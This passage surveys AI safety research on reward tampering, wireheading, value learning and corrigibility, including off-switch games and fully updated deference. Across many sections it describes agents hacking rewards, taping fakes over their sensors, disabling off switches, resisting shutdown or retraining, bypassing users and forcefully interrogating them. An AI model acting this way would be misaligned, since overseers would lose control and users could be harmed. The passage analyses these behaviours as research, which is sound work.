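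An agent that aims to predict its next observation also uses the box, to produce a sequence it can predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use. It tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as it can, and it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of these results, and conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI. But its only aim is to gain information, so its designers would still need a way to give it another task.

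### Tomatoes and a bucket

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small simulated world where an agent can falsify the inputs to its reward function. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, every plant looks watered. They trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

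*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on a text version of this world without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 when the score counted only plants that had actually been watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not state the task, so a model may not have known that the plants needed water. In a boat-race world from the same set, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct its goal raised its score on the intended measure from −9.06 to 21.96. The tomato figures are therefore weak evidence that a model would choose a false view over doing a task it understood.

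Leike, Martic and colleagues acknowledge that the test can seem unfair, even for a trained agent. The agent has no information showing that the bucket isn't a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, because both would produce the same view and the same reward.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse the problem on a second rocks-and-diamonds board. The agent now sees only four cells, above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds that this view shows in the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to a visible cell, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all come off.

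The board has one real diamond, which the agent can push into the goal area in two moves. The agent gets more reward by collecting four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, where its view can show four diamonds at every step.

Holding the reward function fixed does not remove this option. If the reward depends on the latest observation, the agent at step $k$ maximises the expected value of

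$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(O_t; \Theta_k), \qquad O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t).$$

The agent cannot change $\Theta_k$, but it can change $\Theta^O_t$, which describes how the observation depends on the state. In the causal influence diagram, this is the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. According to the paper's Claim 6, a standard reinforcement learner may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's inputs. The numbers on this board show that the agent has this goal here.

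Some changes to an agent's view are harmless, such as those its designers expect when it turns its head. Tampering takes the relationship between the view and the diamonds outside the range the designers intended. The camera may still work perfectly, since a camera with a picture taped over its lens accurately shows the picture. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon was not tampering in this sense. It really did hit the targets, so its reward function received correct information but rewarded the wrong thing.

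### When the agent needs the same view

On this board, the agent and the reward function share one camera. Four fake diamonds cover the agent's whole view, which it may need to decide where to go next, so it has some reason to keep the lens clear. This restrains it only partly, because it could learn the way to the goal area before covering the lens.

If the reward function had a separate camera on the ceiling, the agent could cover that camera without losing any information it needs. Similarly, the reinforcement learner with a delusion box replaces only the reward in its observation and keeps the rest. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their information about the world, so they lose it.

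An agent that blinds itself is at risk if something in the environment can damage its code. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. Its need for information would then only delay the self-deception, and the preparations could themselves be harmful.

### Rewarding the whole history

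One remedy is to give the reward function the full record of actions and observations. Its input then includes both the view of four diamonds and the four visits to the tile that makes fake ones.

Claim 7 is that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some history-based reward function avoids the problem. The proof uses the fact that a deterministic policy prescribes exactly one action after each possible history. The function can therefore reward the agent as long as every past action matches the prescribed one, and stop at the first mismatch. On the board, it would reward one step up, one step to the right, and then standing still. An agent that went to collect fake diamonds would get no reward, whatever its camera showed.

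In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) consider the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended, and a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to that set. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also require a reliable policy. This matters when chance plays a part, because a good history might be only luck. In an uncertain environment, such a policy usually needs observations that carry some information about the task.

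The proof has little practical use, because anyone who could write this reward function would already have the policy and could install it directly. Designers want a function that recognises a finished task however the agent completed it, so that the agent can look for an efficient method. In the tomato world, the record shows that the agent walked to the bucket just before every plant began to look watered. To score this correctly, the function must also encode the fact that a bucket changes the agent's view of the plants, whereas a sprinkler would change the plants themselves.

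Designers could train the reward function on people's feedback instead of writing it by hand. Leike, Krueger and colleagues list several ways this could fail. The trained model might lack the capacity to represent the right function, need too much data to learn it, or generalise badly to new situations. Even with a good model, the agent's behaviour might not come close enough to what the designers intended.

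A history-based reward function also does not stop the agent from replacing it. Once the agent has installed a different function, the old one no longer determines the reward and cannot penalise the change. To guard against this, designers would have to combine the history-based function with a method such as current-reward-function optimisation.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The agent first learns a model $q$ from its actions and observations. Its designers define utility in terms of something that the model represents. If $h$ is the agent's history and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, then

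$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

One of Hibbard's examples has a variable that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can watch the variable or overwrite its own observation with any value. If it watches, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average reward of 0.875 per step. Overwriting the observation makes it lose track of the variable, so its average falls to 0.5.

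| What the guess must match | Average if the agent watches | Average if it overwrites its observation |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Self-deception would make Hibbard's agent do worse, whereas it would help an agent whose guesses only had to match its observations, because that agent could replace every observation with its own guess.

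In his other example, the agent must guess a variable it never observes from two that it does observe. About once in a hundred steps, the world departs from its usual pattern, so old observations become unreliable and the agent has to keep observing to guess well. In both examples, more accurate beliefs about the state bring higher utility, and the agent needs fresh observations to keep them accurate.

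Hibbard (2012), in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, adds two conditions. First, the utility must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise the agent cannot account for having interfered with its own observations. Second, the environment must be partly random. An agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world can predict it without observing it, so it has no reason to keep its observations accurate, although it also gains nothing by deceiving itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that Hibbard showed only that the method works in specific cases.

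The designers' description of the goal must also match something in the model that the agent has learned. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model, where a description may match nothing or several things. The model must also be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

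### When the predictive model changes

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues restate the proposal using a belief state, $B_t$, which summarises the agent's history so that its predictive model can forecast later observations. It may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is $R(B_t; \Theta)$, so observations affect it only by changing what the agent believes. An agent that knows it has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still correctly believe that the goal area is empty.

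But the reward now depends on how the predictive model encodes beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might encode this as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and its replacement as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Tampering could change the encoding, but so could ordinary training. In Hibbard's later design, the agent learns a new model periodically, perhaps at every time step.

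A changing model therefore makes the agent time-inconsistent, as a changing reward function does, and the agent can respond in the same two ways. Claims 8 and 9 describe these responses when the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, because a later version with a different encoding would pursue different outcomes. It could also accept a new model if the reward function were changed to match. Otherwise, it might resist retraining that would improve its predictions.

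Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. It plans as if the current model will guide all its later actions. Its designers must also make it assume that it won't later treat a new model as information about the world. Such an agent won't resist retraining, but it also has no reason to protect the model from damage.

### Reading the belief state correctly

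Leaving the predictive model alone solves the problem only if the reward function correctly identifies from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. If the function also rewards a belief state that doesn't correspond to success, the agent can raise its score by getting into that state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues argue that a correct reward function is possible in principle, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs stays stable when the agent does not tamper with its model. The designers still have to work out that relationship, which may be hard if the belief state is a long list of numbers inside a neural network.

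The belief state must also contain the relevant information. It cannot hold more than the history it summarises, and training a model to predict observations encourages it to track only things that might affect a later observation. The fake-diamond board meets this condition because the agent's view is clear at the start and trying to add a fifth fake clears it again, so the real diamond's position can affect what the camera shows later. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict every later observation without tracking the real diamond. No reward function could then recover the diamond's position from the belief state.

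Designers can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the belief state clearly shows that the task is complete. The agent then has a reason to seek observations that show whether the task is complete, if any are available.

A history-based reward function can reward any task that a belief-based one can, because the belief state is calculated from the history. The belief state has the advantage of being shorter than the history and already containing everything the agent uses to plan. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave it to experiments to determine which kind of function is easier to design or train, and suggest that the best functions may use both the history and the belief state.

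## Treating the value as a hidden fact to be learned

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function has no reason to accept correction, even when it knows that the function may be wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a mild example on the reference site Arbital. A robot must deliver an item and thinks it 60% likely that the user wants it at home and 40% likely that she wants it at the office. It picks "home", the reward function that best explains what it has seen so far, and maximises that. One route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will say so, so the robot takes an inefficient detour to avoid her.

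Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, route length doesn't matter, and the user corrects every mistake. Under the "home" function, the detour is worth 1, but the route past the restaurant is worth only 0.6, because four times in ten the user will send the robot to the office. Averaging the two functions still favors the detour, which scores 0.6, while the restaurant route scores 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Armstrong's agent, which would rather cause three deaths than ask a question, has the same fault.

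Designers can avoid this by keeping the goal's definition fixed and letting only the robot's beliefs change. The goal is to deliver the item where the user wants it, and where she wants it is an ordinary fact that the robot doesn't know. The detour now gives a 60% chance of a correct delivery, while the restaurant route guarantees one, so the robot goes past the restaurant.

### Dewey's value learner

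Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind, the value learner, in 2011. Let $h$ be a complete history of actions and observations up to the end of the task. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The formula scores each possible history $h$ with every candidate utility function $U$ and weights each score by the probability of $U$ given $h$. The history has to include observations the agent hasn't made yet, because with only past observations the formula produces a robot that avoids its user.

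A hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it installs one that always returns the maximum. The essay *value learners and wireheading* explains how a value learner differs, using the example of a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone also judges its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards, but $P(U \mid h)$ is an abstract rule, not a number stored in its memory. If the drone overwrote its memory to record that every delivery is perfect, the overwriting would be one more event in the history, and a sensible rule would not count it as evidence about what the customer ordered. A badly chosen $P(U \mid h)$ can still let the agent steer what it learns.

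### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Dewey left open what counts as evidence about the utility function, and one candidate is human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from what she does, assuming she pursues it more or less efficiently. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in using this method directly. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, since she never shows it where the spare beans are.

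"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" models value learning as a game between a human and a robot. The game has states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function, a discount factor and a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ with an unknown parameter $\theta$. Both players know the prior distribution over $\theta$, but only the human sees its actual value. Both receive the same reward, which gives the robot a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human a reason to teach it. Researchers call the wider family of these models assistance games. The paper's model assumes that $\theta$ never changes, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences change while the robot is working.

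The robot learns by Bayes' rule. It starts with the prior $P(\theta)$ and a likelihood $P(a^H \mid \theta)$, which gives the probability that a person with parameter $\theta$ would take action $a^H$. After seeing the action, it believes

$$P(\theta \mid a^H) = \frac{P(a^H \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)}{\int P(a^H \mid \theta')\, P(\theta')\, d\theta'}.$$

In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at first. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when $\theta$ is below one third, one of each item when it is between one third and two thirds, and two paperclips when it is higher. If she makes two staples, the robot can infer that $\theta$ is below one third and averages one sixth.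 It then expects a value of 75 from 90 staples, 50 from the mixed batch and 15 from 90 paperclips, so it makes staples.

An expert who maximised only her own immediate reward would make one of each item only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49 and the robot assumes she is such an expert. If she makes two staples, she earns 1.02, and the robot infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, she earns 1, and the robot makes the mixed batch, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The mixed demonstration is better for her whenever $51 > 92(1-\theta)$ and $51 > 92\theta$, that is, when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

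A good teacher therefore violates the assumption that the robot makes about her. The paper also tests this in a navigation task with 500 sampled reward functions and simulated humans. Robots that watched instructive demonstrations estimated the reward more accurately, and lost less by acting on their estimates, than robots that watched expert demonstrations. However, the robot has to interpret the teacher's actions correctly, and real people do not agree with it in advance on what their actions mean.

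### What a learner wants from its data

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example of direct learning. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw its causal influence diagram with nodes $D_t$, for the data that the user provides at each step, in place of an implemented reward function. The agent cannot change the intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, but it can affect the data, so they ask what it would gain from affecting them.

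Their answer, Claim 4, applies to the data the same three assumptions that Claim 2 makes about the reward function. The data must be private, which they are not if other people read the user's answers and act on them. They must carry no information about how the world will change. And the rewards must not depend directly on them, as they would if a designer rewarded the agent for each favourable rating. The data can then affect rewards only through the agent's own later actions, so the agent can gain from them only by learning something, and all it can learn about from them is $\Theta_*$. The only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function.

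On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible, even if it is out of the way. The TI-considering agent avoided that tile, and the TI-ignoring agent reached it only because it lay on the way. Suppose the learner thinks at first that the user is equally likely to want diamonds and no rocks, or rocks and no diamonds. Any delivery it makes without asking is then worth 0 on average. If it asks, it will deliver either the one diamond or the two rocks, for an average of 1.5 per step.

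Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that the same incentive might lead an agent to forcefully interrogate the user to find out more about her preferences. Claim 4 doesn't exclude this, because a frightened person may give very informative answers. The agent would hold back only if it thought the user's reward function was likely enough to penalise interrogation. On the board, the reward counts only rocks and diamonds, so interrogation wouldn't reduce it.

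Direct learning also needs a likelihood, which describes how people's answers depend on what they want. The agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the true rewards, so it has no examples to learn this from, and the designers have to specify it. They might assume that people pursue their goals roughly rationally, but an answer that the agent has tampered with may not fit that assumption.

### The off-switch game

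A command to shut down is also data about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study how a learner would use that data. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is $U$, which she knows and the robot doesn't. The robot can bypass her and act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer to her by announcing the action and waiting while she decides whether to press the off switch.

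Take an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$. If the robot defers to someone who never errs, she lets the good action through and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 6. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Switching itself off | Deferring | Deferring beats acting while |
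|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 − 10e | e is below 0.05 |

With these equal stakes, a robot that favours acting defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

The paper proves in general that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The proof relies on the human's decision depending on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth something between 0 and the value of acting, so it would never be the single best option. In the example, a random choice has $e = 0.5$, which makes deferring worth 1.

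For imperfect people, the paper assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise and that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows the action, and $C$ the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

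The term with $\sigma^2$ grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision tracks $U$. The other term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the special assumptions and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Sometimes a robot should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler would press an off switch for no good reason, so it would be irresponsible to give her one.

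Designers can't simply make the robot very unsure of itself, because unwarranted doubt leads to worse decisions. If the evidence supports 95% confidence but the robot has only 60%, it will defer to someone who errs one time in five. It then gets 7.5 on average, when it could have averaged 9 by acting without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also note that their model is limited because the human's decision at the switch is the robot's only source of information about $U$. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

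### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has based an objection on that possibility. The objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, has five premises.

1. The agent maximises expected utility according to its beliefs about what people want, and it expects more evidence to improve its choices.
2. It can gather this evidence by watching and questioning people, and it can prevent them from switching it off while it does so.
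3. At some point, more evidence is no longer worth the cost of getting it. The agent then maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible, as if it had a single fixed function.
4. By that average, it expects to achieve more than people would achieve after switching it off.
5. It can foresee all of this now.

The agent will therefore resist shutdown today, while it is still uncertain. If the average is far from what people want, they can no longer correct the agent.

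In the off-switch example, suppose the human errs 10% of the time and the robot is 60% sure that its action is good. Deferring to her is worth 5. But suppose the robot can also disable the switch and study her until it is 95% sure whether the action is good or bad. It has about a 61% chance of concluding that the action is good, in which case acting is worth 9. Otherwise, it does nothing. This plan is worth 5.5, so the robot disables the switch. If she erred less than 5% of the time, it would defer.

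An agent has reason to let people take over only if their behaviour tends to serve the right goal. If it does, their behaviour is evidence about that goal, and the agent can learn from it. Making the agent believe that it can learn nothing more from watching people might block the plan, but it would also remove the agent's reason to let them take over.

The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has only three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, sees its programmer lunge for the off switch, and concludes that blue was wrong. The AI now has reason to let her switch it off, since people left to themselves will probably do something closer to the right answer than its own guess. But asking her favourite colour is an even better option,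 and when she says red, it fills the universe with red paperclips.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the cooperative learning paper and the off-switch paper, replied that the example depends on an absurd prior. The AI gives zero probability to everything that people actually want, so it cannot learn what they want from any evidence. An agent that begins with a weak, broad prior will converge towards the truth and will act cautiously or ask permission in the meantime. Once it has learned correctly, it need not defer, because shutting it down would be a mistake. Russell added that people would probably also do well with an agent whose final function was slightly wrong, since 99.9% of the achievable value would most likely be far more than they could get on their own.

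Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, with any learning rule people now know how to write, the average of the values the agent still considers possible at that point would be far from human values, and that maximising this average would destroy everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

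Christiano replies that many researchers want an agent that accepts correction precisely because they doubt that anyone can write a prior and a learning rule that give the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Telling them that the problem disappears once the prior is right therefore doesn't help. Designers who make an agent uncertain about values still have to get the learning rule right, though Christiano allows that this uncertainty could still be useful if that limit is a long way off.

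Russell's reply shows that uncertainty isn't what makes the agent dangerous. An agent that resists shutdown because it thinks it knows better is a problem only if it is wrong, but that is the main case in which people want an off switch.

### When the model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives such a case. An action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to a human, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The human knows $\theta$ and advises the agent. One time in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent believes the action is worth $2 + 52\theta$. The agent has the right prior over $\theta$ but doesn't suspect the error.

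An agent with the error expects either 2 or 54 from the action. Both are better than 1, so no advice about $\theta$ can change its choice. The action causes a loss of 50 when $\theta$ is 1, which happens in 5% of games. The human can earn at most 2 in the others, so her average is at best $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 50 = -0.6$. Adding a shutdown command makes no difference, because the agent interprets the command as information about $\theta$ and still expects at least 2 from the action, compared with 0 from shutting down.

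If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the command, the human can average 0.9 by advising the safe alternative and ordering a shutdown if the agent does something else. But an agent that can avoid the states where the button works will do so, and the average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down even when its reward function is correct, so the agent achieves nothing. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, which works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward and fails if it slightly increases it.

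These games show only that such failures are possible. Carey chose the size of the loss and the chance of an error, and neither is an estimate for a real system. Still, a broad prior over $\theta$, as Russell recommends, would not have helped, because the mistake is in the code that turns $\theta$ into reward. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that people can verify, rather than on the agent's entire prior and reward function being correct.

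The likelihood can be wrong too. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines mathematically how wrong an inferred reward function can be when the assumed model of human behaviour is slightly wrong. Many plausible errors, such as a wrong discount factor, matter a great deal. According to the paper, guarantees of accurate inference will probably be very hard to get, because no realistic model of people will be free of errors. This supports Christiano's side of the argument, though the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that inference usually fails.

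### When the agent knows things that the human doesn't

Deference can fail even if the agent has exactly the right values. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the agent each have private information.

In one of their examples, an assistant helps a user to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

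| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user learns nothing about the code. Her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 7/4. The user then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant waits, so her approvals are better informed. Under the best possible pair of policies, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

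If the user can see everything that the assistant sees, the assistant can always defer without loss. Otherwise, Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information can make the best assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always waits, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the best assistant waits for only one of the two types of code, and the average rises to 4/3. They also construct games in which the assistant always waits, but would almost never wait if it could send one extra message.

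The assistant and user in these games share the same payoff, so the user benefits when the assistant bypasses her. The games also assume a single round, free human feedback and a rational user. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant with good values may still not defer to its supervisor, and that giving the supervisor more information can make it defer less. A supervisor who sees an assistant bypass her off switch can't tell from that alone whether it has good values and private information, or bad values.

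### Deference as an aim of its own

These difficulties all arise because the agent defers only when it expects deference to serve some other goal. Designers could instead make deference a goal in itself. Christiano also suggests such a remedy for the delivery robot. If asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it, the user would say no. The robot can learn that answer as an instruction about how to behave, separate from what it learns about where the item should go.

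*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the ordinary task. The deference utility is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. The weights decrease in that order, steeply enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

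For example, if task rewards lie between −10 and 10, the agent can give the task a weight of 1 and deference a weight of 43. It then loses 86 on deference by acting without approval and can gain at most 20 on the task. In the off-switch game, a robot that was 95% sure of its action would gain 0.5 by overriding a human who errs one time in ten, but with these weights it waits. It would still wait if it were completely sure, because the loss from acting without approval doesn't depend on how sure it is.

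Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth, whatever private information the two sides have. Waiting can lower the average payoff, as in the file-deletion game without messages, where it falls from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi's agent can send messages, and if it tells the user which type of code it has, she can approve only the two combinations that work, for an average of 2.

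The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It bounds the chance that an imperfectly trained agent will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But the theorem requires the safety margins to exceed a quantity that grows as the agent gives more weight to the future. Given how the weights are ordered, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, meaning the agent values a reward at the next step less than a ninth as much as the same reward now. The bound then grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon gives no assurance.

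Deference also needs its own value input, because a real system must measure whether it has deferred. Nayebi acknowledges that the proofs leave designers with the problem of training accurate signals for deference and the other utilities. An agent that satisfied a faulty measure of deference could be as hard to correct as one with a faulty measure of the task. Deference is also not enough to make an agent useful. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the conditions for accepting correction and still do harm on average, unless its overseer is alert enough to stop bad actions.

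AI companies have also begun to ask for deference directly. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks them generally to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight over their other aims during the current phase of AI development. Its reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. In the off-switch game, a robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, but Anthropic's reason still applies to a confident model, because its confidence may result from those flaws.

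## Learning a value from corrupted evidence

An agent that is learning a value may receive some false evidence because a sensor has failed, a person has made a mistake or the agent itself has interfered. How much the agent can still learn depends on what it knows in advance about the errors.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study this with the corrupt-reward Markov decision process,

$$\mu = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot R, C \rangle.$$

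A corrupt reward Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, rewards and transition function, plus the true reward function $\dot R$ and the corruption function $C$, which turns true rewards into observed ones. The agent doesn't know $\dot R$ or $C$, only that its world belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$ of such processes. Regret measures its performance as the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew from the start which world it was in.

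### A limit on every agent

Suppose the class allows every possible reward function and every possible corruption function. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem states that for any policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$, the worst-case regret satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\check\pi} \text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t).$$

So even the best policy can only halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

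The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value. The mirror world's corruption function cancels this change, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so a higher reward in one means a lower reward in the other.

Suppose a household robot can either stand in the shower, where its sensor shows 1, or bake cakes, where the sensor shows 0. In one world these readings are correct, and in the mirror world they are reversed. A robot that always stands in the shower loses nothing in the first world and 1 per step in the mirror world. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.5 per step in both. No policy has a better worst case, however long the robot collects data, because the sensor shows the same readings in both worlds.

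### Limiting the corruption

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues therefore restrict the corruption. They assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can't get trapped, it can stay in any state, and at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

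Even under these assumptions, a learner that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can do badly. In some classes that satisfy them, its average regret per step approaches $1 - 1/|\mathcal{S}^{\text{risky}}|$, no better than that of an agent that maximises observed reward. With 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. After visiting every state, the learner settles in the one whose observed reward is the best evidence of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, the learner can't find out, because its only evidence about the state comes from the state itself.

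An agent can limit the damage by quantilising, which means it visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above some threshold, and stays there. This helps because an agent that maximises observed reward is drawn to falsely high readings. With 100 states and at most two corrupt, the paper's bound on the quantilising agent's average regret is about 0.26. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. But the agent still doesn't know which readings are false, and it gives up some reward even when all of them are true.

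### A value learner that settles in the wrong state

Researchers disagreed about whether cooperative inverse reinforcement learning would prevent wireheading. Some argued that such a robot has no incentive to corrupt its data, since it uses a person's actions only as evidence. Others replied that the robot still depends on a signal that can be false. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues support the second view with a two-state example.

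Call the states the workshop and the hall. The robot can go to the workshop, go to the hall, or wait and let its supervisor's action influence where it ends up. She wants it in the workshop. When it waits in the hall, she signals it to go there, which works half the time. But the robot misperceives her in the hall and always sees a signal to stay. It considers two explanations:

| What the supervisor wants | What she signals in the hall | The robot's view of her signal | What the robot expects to observe |
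|---|---|---|---|
| The robot in the workshop | "Go", which works half the time | False | A "stay" signal, then a move to the workshop half the time |
| The robot in the hall | "Stay", which works half the time | Accurate | A "stay" signal, then a move to the workshop half the time |

Both explanations, $H_1$ and $H_2$, give the same probability to any data $D$ the robot could collect. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them never change:

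$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

If the robot starts out thinking that accurate perception is nine times as likely as misperception, it will still think so after a million observations. It concludes that she wants it in the hall, stays there, and incurs the maximum possible regret. Going to the workshop doesn't help. The robot sees her correctly there, but her actions have no effect on whether it moves to the hall, so it can't learn from them which room she prefers.

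When Tom Everitt posted a version of the example online, one reader suspected that the trouble came from letting the robot, but not the supervisor, choose to go from the workshop to the hall. Everitt answered that chance could take the robot to the hall, and that it only needs to be able to stay there. The trouble arises because the supervisor's behaviour in the workshop carries no information about the hall.

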